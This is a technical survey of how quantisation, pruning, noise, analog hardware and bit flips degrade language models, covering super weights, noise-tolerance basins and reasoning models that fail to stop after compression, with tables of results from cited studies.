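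Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* model card calls the speed-up "lossless". Moonshot ran all its published benchmarks on the 4-bit model, so the scores are a fair guide to what users get. But without scores for a 16-bit model with the same training, readers can't judge whether the rounding made the model worse.

Moonshot AI has since extended the approach to activations. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters and describes quantisation-aware training with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. At 4.25 bits per weight, that many parameters would take about 1.5 terabytes, compared with 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits.

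For such models, the developer's low-bit file is the right baseline for measuring later damage. Unpacking it to 16 bits makes it larger without adding information. Converting it to another 4-bit format alters the weights again, even though the number of bits barely changes, because the two formats allow different values. With the same scale, a 4-bit integer format can store a 5 exactly, but MXFP4 must round it to 4 or 6.

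*Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* describes a conversion of this kind. Moonshot's official release of Kimi K2.6, with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, scored 89.62% on MMLU. A version converted to MXFP4 by simple rounding, with activations also rounded to 4 bits, scored 89.05%. The test used only the probabilities the model gave to the candidate answers, so the small drop is a poor guide to how well the converted model writes long answers.

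## Changing one weight, or adding noise to all of them

Long pretraining can make a model more sensitive to random changes in its weights, but large models still tolerate a good deal of them. Adding a small random number to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B leaves it just as good at solving mathematics problems, but setting a single weight of Llama-7B to zero makes it write gibberish. Both results can hold because small errors across billions of weights partly cancel, while a few weights produce a signal that all the later layers rely on.

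### A single weight in Llama-7B

Yu, Wang and colleagues at Notre Dame and Apple set one weight of the original Llama-7B to zero in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024). For comparison, they kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest others, some of which were larger than it. In a third version, they removed the one weight but restored the large activation it normally produces. Accuracy is given in per cent, averaged over seven tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

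| Version | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity | LAMBADA | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.67 | 7.08 | 73.5 | 70.1 |
| One weight removed | 1,211 | 764 | 0.5 | 35.1 |
| 7,000 others removed | 6.08 | 7.57 | 69.9 | 69.2 |
| One weight removed, activation restored | 721 | 476 | 12.8 | 50.1 |

In these results, perplexity rose 214-fold on WikiText-2 and 108-fold on C4, less than the three orders of magnitude Yu and colleagues describe. Guessing would average about 29% accuracy on these tests. The damaged model kept roughly a sixth of the original model's margin above that, although Yu and colleagues describe its remaining accuracy as guessing.

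They call such a weight a super weight. Most of the models they examined have one to three, and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has six. Nearly all are in early layers, although one of the four in OLMo-7B is in layer 24. Instruction tuning did not change their positions in the models they checked.

### How the weight creates a massive activation

Every super weight they found is in the down matrix, the last matrix of the feed-forward block. This matrix turns the activations of the block's neurons into an addition to the residual stream. Entry j of that addition is

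y(j) = Σ W(j,k) × h(k)

where h(k) is the activation of neuron k and W(j,k) is the weight that connects it to entry j. In Llama-7B, the super weight connects neuron 7,003 of layer 2 to entry 3,968 of the residual stream. At certain tokens this neuron is extremely active. If its activation were 300 and the weight were 2, their product would be 600, while the thousands of other terms might add up to only a few units. The one product then determines the entry almost entirely.

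This makes a super weight easy to find. The researcher runs one prompt through the model and records the largest input and output of every down matrix. If both spike in the same layer, the input spike's position gives k and the output spike's position gives j. The researcher sets that weight to zero and repeats the search until the spikes are mostly gone.

Earlier researchers had called the output spike a massive activation. The residual stream carries it through the later layers at the same size and position. Removing the super weight shrinks the spike by 75%.

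Later layers depend on the spike partly because of normalisation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this in Llama and Qwen models. Before a layer uses a token's vector, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries, one of them 600 and the rest about 1. Its root mean square is 9.4, so after division the spike is 64 and the other entries are about 0.11. The result is nearly the same whatever the other entries were. Such a token gives attention heads a fixed target, called an attention sink. When no other token is relevant to a head, the head can attend to the sink and add little to the residual stream.

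The loss of the massive activation explains only part of the damage. Restoring it recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy but left perplexity at 721. The super weight also contributes to the same entry of the residual stream at every other token, and restoring the activation does not replace those contributions.

Without its super weight, Llama-7B gave "the" about twice its usual probability, a full stop five times and a comma ten times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. The damaged model's first choice was "the", at 9.0%. The collapsed 2-bit Llama that Zhou and colleagues studied also predicted such tokens.

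The exact value of the super weight seems to matter much less than its presence. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors between 0 and 3 and found that moderate amplification slightly improved average accuracy. This helps explain why ordinary quantisation does not destroy a model when it rounds the super weight, since rounding changes a large weight by only a small percentage. AWQ protects the super weight further by scaling it up before rounding, by a factor of 12 in Llama-7B.

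The massive activation does more harm when activations are rounded as well as weights. Simple 8-bit rounding of both raised OLMo-7B's perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70. Keeping the largest activation in each set at 16 bits lowered it to 7.80. This hardly helped Mistral-7B, which had lost little from the rounding.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that the peak size of these activations varies with the inverse square root of weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights. Quadrupling weight decay therefore halves the peak.

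### The 2026 replication

In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal on ten models. For five of them they used coordinates that they attribute to Yu and colleagues, although Apple's published list does not include Llama-3-8B. All five collapsed in perplexity:

| Model | Weights removed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
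|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6 → 27.0 | 61.6 → 49.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 | 67.5 → 62.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 | 73.5 → 51.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 | 75.3 → 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 | 73.9 → 48.2 |

OLMo-7B is the exception on the multiple-choice tests. Its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, yet it kept nearly three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on ARC-Easy. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to withstand damage, and that a model may still be able to choose among four supplied answers when it can no longer write coherent text. Neither point explains why Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are about the same size and took the same tests, dropped to chance accuracy. A simpler possible explanation is that Subramanian and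 colleagues removed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B.

Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights in the down matrices of the other five models. Three were Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the others were a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Perplexity barely moved, and ARC-Easy accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. They conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models.

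The result does not support that conclusion, because Subramanian and colleagues never looked for activation spikes in those five models. It shows that a very large weight can be unimportant, as Yu and colleagues had already found when they removed 7,000 of them from Llama-7B. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that the activation method may catch weights that a ranking by size misses. There is reason to expect spikes in these model families, because *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports massive activations in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, with larger ones in larger models. That doesn't prove that a single weight produces them, but it makes the five models good candidates for testing with the activation method.

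The replication also checked whether the choice of prompt affects the search. Across 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, the same nine positions in OLMo-1B were always among those producing the largest spikes. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for that model, so at least seven of these positions produce consistent spikes but are not on their list.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, applied the activation method to several mixture-of-experts models. All of them had candidate super weights, meaning that the input and output of a down matrix both exceeded 50 at some point. But only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherently when Wesel removed the candidates. Some spikes appeared with one prompt but disappeared when averaged over 100 varied prompts, so searching with a single prompt can produce false candidates.

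Qwen3-MoE depended on three weights, each in a different expert in layers 1 to 3. Without them, it produced strings of repeated symbols, though it still scored above chance on 570 MMLU questions. Wesel generated the text at a very high randomness setting because the damaged model often ended its answer immediately at ordinary settings.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already reported that removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B makes its output repetitive and uninformative. Wesel's three weights are in those experts. Yet when Lasby and colleagues removed half of this model's experts with REAP, its score on code fell by less than two points. REAP keeps experts with large outputs, so it would probably keep these three.

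Wesel suggests that most mixture-of-experts models avoid super weights because their training spreads tokens evenly among experts. Qwen3 balances this load over a whole training batch instead of over each small part of it, which lets experts specialise more. Wesel did not test this explanation, which would require expensive training runs. The models also differ in other ways, including the training algorithm.

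### Noise in every weight

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, changed every weight at once:

w′ = w + α × z

Here z is a random number drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the noise scale α is the standard deviation of the change to each weight. At α = 0.001, about two thirds of the weights change by less than 0.001.

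For the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, scores on MMLU (76%) and GSM8K (84%) did not change up to α = 0.0015. Its safety score stayed perfect up to 0.001. Scores on HumanEval, a programming test, declined slightly at first and then collapsed:

| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.005 | 0.0055 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (%) | 88 | 89 | 86 | 80 | 74 | 54 | 45 | 11 | 0 |

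Different random draws gave nearly identical curves. Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin, and elsewhere in the paper they give basin sizes from 0.003 to 0.03. The higher figures are hard to reconcile with a programming score that reaches zero at 0.006.

The basin's width varies with the task. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was narrower for programming than for general knowledge. Chen and colleagues also report that easier tests such as MMLU tend to have wider basins than harder ones such as GPQA. The basin was wider in larger models. Qwen2.5-0.5B had no clear flat region, while the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as that of the 7-billion-parameter model.

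The basin's floor looks flat partly because of how researchers measure performance. When Chen and colleagues scored models by the probabilities they assigned to text, performance declined smoothly from the start. A right-or-wrong score changes only when a shift in probability is large enough to change an answer. They argue that scoring doesn't fully explain the flat floor, because inside the basin a model often reworded its solution and still reached the right result.

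Much stronger noise in a single layer can also cause gradual damage. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, added noise to one layer at a time of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can name pictures. They varied the share of the layer's units that received noise and set its standard deviation at 1.1 to 2 times each affected weight. The mildest settings cut correct naming by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the most severe left only 10–25% of names correct.

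### Training a model to tolerate noise

Chen and colleagues also tried to widen the basin during training. Their optimiser, GO, adds fresh noise to the weights before each prediction, calculates the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies it to the clean ones. They used it with α = 0.01 to train a 127-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and compared the result with a model trained by AdamW, a standard optimiser. These are the losses after they added noise to the finished models:

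| α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 3.13 | 3.68 | 6.08 | 7.41 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.13 | 3.19 | 3.36 | 3.52 |

The noise-trained model is slightly worse than the other model at low noise, matches it at the noise scale used in training, and does far better above that scale. At α = 0.035, its perplexity is about 34, while the other model's is about 1,650. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which Watts and colleagues used to limit damage from quantisation, reached a loss of 5.01 at the same noise scale with its stronger setting.

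GO also reduced forgetting during later training. Before fine-tuning on instructions, the GO model's loss on the original kind of web text was slightly higher than the AdamW model's, at 2.97 against 2.94. After fine-tuning, it was lower, at 3.37 against 3.49. Chen and colleagues did not test the method on models with billions of parameters.

These results also show that α values are not comparable between models. At α = 0.005, Qwen2.5-7B had lost half its programming score, but the small AdamW model barely changed. The two tests differ, and α is not adjusted for the magnitude of a model's weights. Such differences could explain some of the apparent effect of model size.

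### Why both findings can be true

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues ran both experiments on the same model, but their results are compatible. For example, in a model with 7 billion parameters, noise with α = 0.0015 changes a super weight of 0.8 by about 0.2%, whereas removing the weight changes it by 100%.

Adding the noise moves the model a distance of α × √N, or about 125, across all its weights, while removing the super weight moves it only 0.8. But the noise spreads that distance over 7 billion weights, so each one changes very little.

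Independent errors also partly cancel. If an output adds up 10,000 inputs of size 1, noise of 0.0015 in each weight typically shifts the result by 0.15. If every error had the same sign, the shift would be 15. Chen and colleagues confirmed that the direction in which the weights change matters by searching for the most harmful direction. Models lost all the abilities tested when their weights were moved the smallest distance tried in that direction.

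They also derived a guarantee for movement in any direction:

new score ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

Here p is the model's average score under noise of scale σ, d is the distance its weights then move, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee applies to the average score of noisy copies, both before and after the move. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 leaves a guaranteed score of 61%. Deleting the super weight is a move of 0.8, which leaves a guaranteed score of practically zero. A wide basin therefore does not guarantee that a model will still perform well after a single large weight is deleted.

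Subramanian and colleagues found that moderate changes to certain weights can also severely damage a model. When they fine-tuned OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy's training questions, updating only 100 weights selected as super weights, accuracy fell from 60.7% to 25.3%. Updating 4,096 random weights in the same matrices raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran that comparison only once. In the failed runs, training changed the selected weights by about 8% on average. Yu and colleagues had found that slightly amplifying a super weight could help, so the damage probably comes from training many important weights together while the rest stay fixed.

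### Scoring how fragile each weight is

Between one weight and all of them lies the question of which groups of weights a model can least afford to lose. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breach in the Shield*, propose a score called first-order local influence, or FI. For a single weight and a single question it is

FI = g(chosen)² / Σ p(y) × g(y)²

where p(y) is the probability of answer y, and g(y) is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes as the weight changes. The numerator measures the effect on the model's chosen answer, and the denominator measures the effect on the whole set of answers. FI is high when a change to the weight acts mainly on the chosen answer.

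Because FI is a ratio, it does not reflect how strongly a weight affects the output. If a small change to one weight shifts every answer's probability twice as much as the same change to another, the two weights have the same score. When a question has only two possible answers, every weight that affects their probabilities gets the same score on that question. Dai and colleagues regard this independence of scale as an advantage, but it means that FI does not measure how much damage deleting a weight would do.

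FI did identify harmful deletions in the multiple-choice tests. On MMLU's geography questions, removing the 1% of weights with the highest FI could push accuracy below guessing, while removing a random 5% had little effect. A random 5% cut has a 95% chance of missing any particular super weight, so it usually can't show the effect of removing one.

The difference was less consistent when models wrote full answers. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, in per cent, after the removal of 6% or 10% of its weights:

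| Model | Intact | 6%, high FI | 6%, random | 10%, high FI | 10%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 43 | 38 | 41 | 9 | 42 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42 | 40 | 38 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 19 |
| Qwen2-7B | 41 | 3 | 35 | 3 | 20 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 |

Qwen2-7B was almost useless after losing the 6% of its weights chosen by FI, but Llama-3-8B did slightly better after that cut than after losing 6% at random. Removing 12% at random left every model with a win rate of 10% or less. These tests compare FI only with random removal, so they don't show whether FI finds fragile weights better than a simpler score such as Wanda's.

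Dai and colleagues also used FI to protect weights when merging two fine-tuned models. The protection raised average accuracy by about one point with two merging methods and made no real difference with a third.

### Analog chips

Analog chips add noise to a model's weights in ordinary use. They store weights as physical quantities, such as the charge in flash-memory cells, and multiply by them inside the memory. This saves the energy of moving weights to a processor, but the stored values are never exact. They vary between cells and drift over time.

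Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, modelled the error as

w′ = w × (1 + σ × z)

where z is again a standard normal random number. This noise is proportional to the weight, unlike the noise in Chen and colleagues' tests. At σ = 0.15, a weight of 0.02 has an error of about 0.003 and a weight of 0.8 has one of about 0.12. A super weight would still be in no danger of vanishing, since that would take an error more than six times the standard deviation. The errors stay fixed while the model writes, as they would on a chip that someone has programmed once.

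Feng and colleagues compared diffusion language models with ordinary autoregressive ones, which commit to one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion model starts with a masked sequence and fills it in over many rounds, beginning with the positions where it is confident.

The attention and feed-forward multiplications ran on a cluster of 16 analog chips, and the rest ran digitally. At σ = 0.15, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while that of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model of similar size, fell from 70.2% to 62.8%. In simulations at σ = 0.3, two diffusion models beat two autoregressive ones on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 20 to 45 points depending on the benchmark.

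Timing seems to matter more to the advantage than averaging the noise over many rounds. When Feng and colleagues forced a small diffusion model to commit to a token in round 0, 83.5% of what followed differed from the comparison output. Waiting until round 8 reduced this to 26.5%. By then the model had more context, so noise was less likely to make it choose a wrong token and cause errors in everything after it. Averaging does not explain the advantage, because drawing new noise in every round gave no consistent benefit.

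LLaDA's advantage also depends on how many rounds it runs:

| Rounds | Digital accuracy (%) | Analog accuracy (%) | Relative loss (%) | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 38.1 | 22.7 | 40.4 | 0.73 |
| 128 | 64.2 | 50.3 | 21.7 | 1.42 |
| 256 | 70.2 | 62.8 | 10.5 | 2.81 |
| 512 | 74.1 | 71.2 | 3.9 | 5.58 |

With 64 rounds, LLaDA lost a larger share of its accuracy than Llama-3-8B, which lost 31.6%. Feng and colleagues give no time or energy figures for Llama, so it is unclear how much of either the extra robustness requires.

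Training may account for part of the gap between these two models. Llama-3-8B was trained on 6.5 times as much text, which Feng and colleagues treat as an advantage that did not help it. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that it could be a handicap, since longer pretraining made their models more sensitive to noise. Smaller models with matched training provide a fairer comparison. At 125 million parameters, analog noise raised loss by 0.75% in the autoregressive model and 0.19% in the diffusion model. The diffusion model was still more robust, but both increases were small.

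### Flipped bits in digital memory

Memory faults can also corrupt weights by flipping a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Unlike Gaussian noise, a flip changes only one weight, by an amount that depends on which bit flips. Wesel suggests that a single flipped bit might break a model.

In the common float16 format, five of the 16 bits hold an exponent, which sets the scale of the number. Flipping one of these bits can reduce a super weight from 0.8 to 0.003, which practically deletes it. But a 7-billion-parameter model has 112 billion bits at this precision, and only a few of them would have this effect, so a random fault is extremely unlikely to hit one.

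A fault is much more likely to make an ordinary weight enormous. One in every 16 bits is a weight's highest exponent bit, and flipping it turns a weight of 0.02 into 1,311. If that weight is in a down matrix, even a neuron with an activation of 1 would add 1,311 to an entry of the residual stream, creating a false massive activation. Normalisation would then shrink the vector's other entries, which carry most of the token's information.

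Storing weights as 4-bit integers limits this damage, because one flip can move a weight by at most eight of its 15 steps. A flip in a scale shared by a group of weights is more serious, because it changes every weight in the group. Error-correcting memory, which is common in data centres, repairs single flipped bits, so the risk is greater on consumer hardware without it.

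## Reasoning models that run long or never stop after compression

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. It splits a problem into steps, checks them, sometimes tries another approach, and then produces a marker that ends the reasoning and begins the reply. The working for a competition mathematics problem often takes more than 10,000 tokens.

After compression, a reasoning model can fail to solve a problem, find the answer but never stop writing, or find the answer and stop only after writing more than it did before. An accuracy score does not distinguish an answer that never ends from a wrong one, and it does not measure extra length. All three kinds of damage occur, in proportions that vary with the model, the compression method and the task.

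### Do small errors add up?

The damage is usually explained by small errors building up, since one slip can spoil everything after it. If fatal errors occurred once per 1,000 tokens on average, only one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would contain none.

Compressed reasoning models do far better than that, so most errors can't be fatal. Some change only the wording, and a model that checks its work can correct others. To find where the errors start, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) compared the next-token probabilities of a 16-bit model and its 3-bit AWQ copy on identical text. The two differed most at words that start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and least at mathematical symbols and formatting. The difference, measured by KL divergence at each position, tended to be larger where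 the 16-bit model was more uncertain (rank correlation 0.92).

A small disturbance can therefore make a model reconsider when it was already close to doing so, but does not usually disrupt a routine calculation. Removing layers, by contrast, damages even single-digit arithmetic.

Lotfi and colleagues then sorted the wrong answers of the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the 500 problems of MATH-500, a set of competition-style questions. They counted separately the cases in which the model had reached the right answer but did not give it as its final one:

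| Version | All errors | Right answer reached, then dropped | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72 | 19 | 53 |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 142 | 39 | 103 |
| FlatQuant, 4-bit weights and activations | 168 | 64 | 104 |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 265 | 139 | 126 |

Dropped answers account for 120 of the 193 additional errors with AWQ, but only 20 of 70 with GPTQ. Other errors roughly doubled under all three methods, so quantisation also reduced the model's ability to solve the problems. In a larger model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, 3-bit AWQ cut average accuracy over five benchmarks from 61.3% to 46.8%, but the reasoning grew by only about 5%, so running long explains little of that loss.

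Lotfi and colleagues tested whether words like "Wait" cause some of the damage by lowering the logits of 50 such words by a fixed amount at every step. In the AWQ copy, the number of dropped answers fell from 139 to 58, and total errors fell from 265 to 194. Suppressing 50 random words had almost no effect, and suppressing the words on which the two models agreed most made reasoning less accurate and up to 41% longer. The penalty also made the intact model slightly more accurate and its output about 10% shorter, so part of the gain comes from correcting a habit the model had before quantisation.

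### Pruned models that never finish

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2026) reported on six pruned reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four were distillations of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on its worked answers, and two were OpenThinker3 models. The researchers pruned them mainly with SparseGPT, calibrated on the models' own reasoning. They tested the models on 262 of the harder MATH-500 problems, the 30 problems of the AIME-25 mathematics competition, and 95 easy and medium programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. Each model had four attempts at each problem, and an answer that reached the limit of 16,384 tokens counted as wrong.

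For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Weights removed | MATH-500 correct | unfinished | AIME-25 correct | unfinished | LiveCodeBench correct | unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 1.7 | 42.5 | 20.0 | 59.2 | 16.3 |
| 10% | 84.7 | 2.3 | 31.7 | 20.0 | 58.4 | 17.4 |
| 50% | 83.6 | 7.8 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 42.1 | 36.1 |
| 60% | 70.2 | 21.8 | 22.5 | 56.7 | 14.7 | 65.8 |
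| 70% | 21.9 | 73 | 5.0 | 80.8 | – | – |

Removing half the weights barely changed scores on MATH-500 but lowered them by 17 points on LiveCodeBench. On AIME-25, accuracy fell by 11 points at 10% sparsity while the share of unfinished answers stayed the same. Failure to stop therefore can't explain that drop, though some of it may be chance because the test has only 30 problems.

The same model did worse when pruned with Wanda, calibrated on C4 web text. At 50% sparsity, it scored 19.2% on AIME-25 and 31.8% on LiveCodeBench, and left about half its answers unfinished. Since both the method and the calibration text differed, the comparison doesn't show which caused the difference.

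Nguyen and colleagues looked only at problems that the intact model had solved, to separate failure to stop from loss of ability. When sparsity increased from 50% to 60%, the share of these MATH-500 problems that the 7-billion-parameter model never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. The share it finished with a wrong answer rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%. The results were worse on LiveCodeBench, where at 60% sparsity the model never finished 48% of the programs and got just over half of the others wrong.

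### Whether more tokens help

A model that runs out of tokens might simply need more of them. Nguyen and colleagues let the unfinished AIME-25 answers continue to 65,536 tokens:

| Model and sparsity | Unfinished at 16,384 | Finished by 65,536 | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, intact | 15 | 15 | 2 |
| 14 billion, 50% | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| 14 billion, 60% | 73 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 billion, 70% | 107 | 0 | 0 |

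The larger limit let lightly pruned models finish, but it hardly raised their accuracy. Even the intact model got only 2 of its 15 late answers right. Many unfinished answers therefore belong to problems the model can't solve anyway, and measuring accuracy only on finished answers overstates the model's ability by leaving these problems out.

Other unfinished answers already contain the solution. On MATH-500 at 60% sparsity, the correct result appeared in 41% of the 7-billion-parameter model's unfinished answers and 39% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. It typically appeared after about 2,000 tokens, and the model used the remaining 14,000 to check, revise or repeat itself. Nguyen and colleagues identified these cases by searching the text for phrases such as "thus the answer is", a method that agreed with another language model's judgement in 96% of 250 cases.

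They also calculated how accurate the models would be if such answers counted as correct. At 60% sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter model would rise from 70.2% to 75.2%, a third of the way back to its intact score of 85.1%. The 14-billion-parameter model would rise from 67.6% to 70.0%, compared with 88.4% when intact. These gains are smaller than the shares of 41% and 39% imply, perhaps because the calculation used a stricter rule for what counts as stating the answer. Even the higher shares would add only about nine and eight points, leaving both models well below their intact scores. Failure to commit to a correct answer therefore accounts for a substantial part of the loss at this sparsity, but not all of it in either model.

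### Why they don't stop

At up to 60% sparsity, the pruned 7-billion-parameter model still predicts the end-of-reasoning marker at the end of a good solution, but it often fails to reach such a point in its own text. Nguyen and colleagues fed it the intact model's correct solutions to AIME-25 problems and measured the probability it gave the marker where the intact model had stopped. The probability was 0.998 at 50% sparsity, 0.957 at 60% and 0.036 at 70%.

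Pruned models repeat themselves even after the answer is clear. The researchers gave them the start of a correct solution, up to a point where the answer was clear, and let them continue. They counted a paragraph as repeated if its eight-word sequences largely matched those of an earlier one. At 60% sparsity, a repeated paragraph followed a new one 6.4% of the time, compared with 2.6% in the intact model. A repeated paragraph followed another repeated one 33% of the time, compared with 3% in the intact model.

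By this measure, a run of repeated paragraphs lasts 1 / (1 − 0.33), or about 1.5 paragraphs, on average. Endless answers are therefore not typical of these continuations, most of which ended. Either a few answers repeat for a very long time, or models also repeat the same reasoning in new wording, which the measure misses.

### Steering a model towards an answer

Nguyen and colleagues used these continuations to build a remedy that needs no training. They sorted them into those that stopped and those that ran to the limit, averaged the residual-stream vectors of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, r, is a direction associated with finishing. While the pruned model writes, the program adds a multiple of r to the residual stream at one layer:

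x′ = x + α × n × r / ‖r‖

Here n is the typical length of the vectors at that layer, and α, usually between 0.5 and 2, sets the strength. One direction per model works at every sparsity, but the researchers chose α separately for each pruned copy.

With steering, the 7-billion-parameter model at 60% sparsity finished 88.5% of its MATH-500 answers, up from 78.2%, and its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 73.7%. Its LiveCodeBench accuracy rose from 14.7% to 19.5%, and its AIME-25 accuracy did not change. Across all six models, the average gain was 3.7 points at 60% sparsity and 1.6 points without pruning.

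Some unfinished answers would be correct on a second attempt even without steering, so the researchers also reran the pruned models without it. On MATH-500 at 60% sparsity, the rerun corrected 17% of the unfinished answers, while steering corrected 26–44%, depending on the model. For answers that had finished but were wrong, steering did no better than a rerun (31% versus 32%). Steering helps models stop, as intended, but does not restore lost ability.

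Training can restore some of the lost accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the weights left after pruning, LiveCodeBench accuracy at 60% sparsity rose to 33.4%, compared with 19.5% with steering. The training examples came from the unpruned 14-billion-parameter model, so the smaller model may have learned new skills as well as recovering old ones.

### Correct answers that never end

An earlier study, from April 2026, found endless text in models that don't reason at length. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, used four Qwen2.5 models specialised for mathematics or code. They removed the feed-forward neurons that were least active on the model's own task relative to question answering and small talk. They call it a trap when a model fails to produce its end-of-text marker or falls into a loop. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the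 share of answers that ended in a trap, in per cent:

| Neurons removed | Maths, 7 billion | Maths, 1.5 billion | Code, 7 billion | Code, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 / 0.5 | 84.0 / 0.9 | 85.4 / 0 | 62.8 / 0 |
| 10% | 92.2 / 2.4 | 82.1 / 1.4 | 79.3 / 2.0 | 45.1 / 2.5 |
| 15% | 89.2 / 16.9 | 76.5 / 4.4 | 74.4 / 1.5 | 38.4 / 7.5 |
| 20% | 85.7 / 27.5 | 68.9 / 5.6 | 65.9 / 6.0 | 32.9 / 18.0 |
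| 25% | 82.9 / 45.7 | 63.0 / 10.6 | 59.8 / 7.5 | 22.0 / 52.5 |
| 30% | 68.7 / 99.7 | 47.4 / 28.1 | 51.2 / 11.5 | 19.5 / 54.0 |

Siam and colleagues report that traps increase sharply once more than 15–20% of the neurons are removed. This holds for the larger mathematics model and the smaller code model, but in the larger code model traps increased slowly, reaching only 13% with 35% of the neurons removed.

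The larger mathematics model almost never stopped properly after losing 30% of its neurons, yet it got 68.7% of the problems right. It usually gave a complete answer and then kept printing symbols or repeated phrases, and Siam and colleagues counted such answers as correct. Its score would have been close to zero under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, which gives no credit to an answer that never ends. This fault is easier to fix than a reasoning model's failure to settle on an answer, because a program can cut off the text once the answer appears. Fine-tuning reduced the model's trap rate from 99.7% to 22.8% and raised its accuracy to 80.6%.

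### Longer reasoning after quantisation

Quantisation can lengthen reasoning without lowering accuracy. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measure this with the token inflation ratio:

I = (average reasoning tokens of the quantised model / average of the original) − 1

They calculated it for six tests of mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning, and then averaged the six ratios. Each test had 100 questions, apart from AIME-25 with its 30. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, followed by token inflation:

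| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| 4 bits, simple rounding | 61.2 / +43% | 75.6 / +43% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6 / +12% | 74.6 / +4% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 73.2 / +8% | 74.1 / +14% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1 / +49% | 74.7 / +19% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7 / +276% | 68.4 / +33% |

Simple rounding to 4 bits left Qwen3-30B as accurate as before but made its reasoning 43% longer. Quantising the same model to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its accuracy by only a tenth of a point but made it use 19% more tokens.

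Most of the very large figure for Qwen3-4B under 3-bit AWQ comes from two programming tests. On MBPP, a set of short, basic tasks, average reasoning grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609 while accuracy fell from 92% to 41%. Many of those answers had probably stopped making progress, so this is closer to a failure to stop than to reasoning that just takes more tokens.

Lian and colleagues split Qwen3-30B's questions by whether the 16-bit model had answered them correctly. Quantisation lengthened the output more on the questions the 16-bit model had got right, and on some of the others the quantised copies wrote less. They suggest that on the questions it had got right, the model still has a valid route to the answer after quantisation but needs more steps to follow it. Lotfi and colleagues found that quantised models reopen questions they have already solved, which would also lengthen the output.

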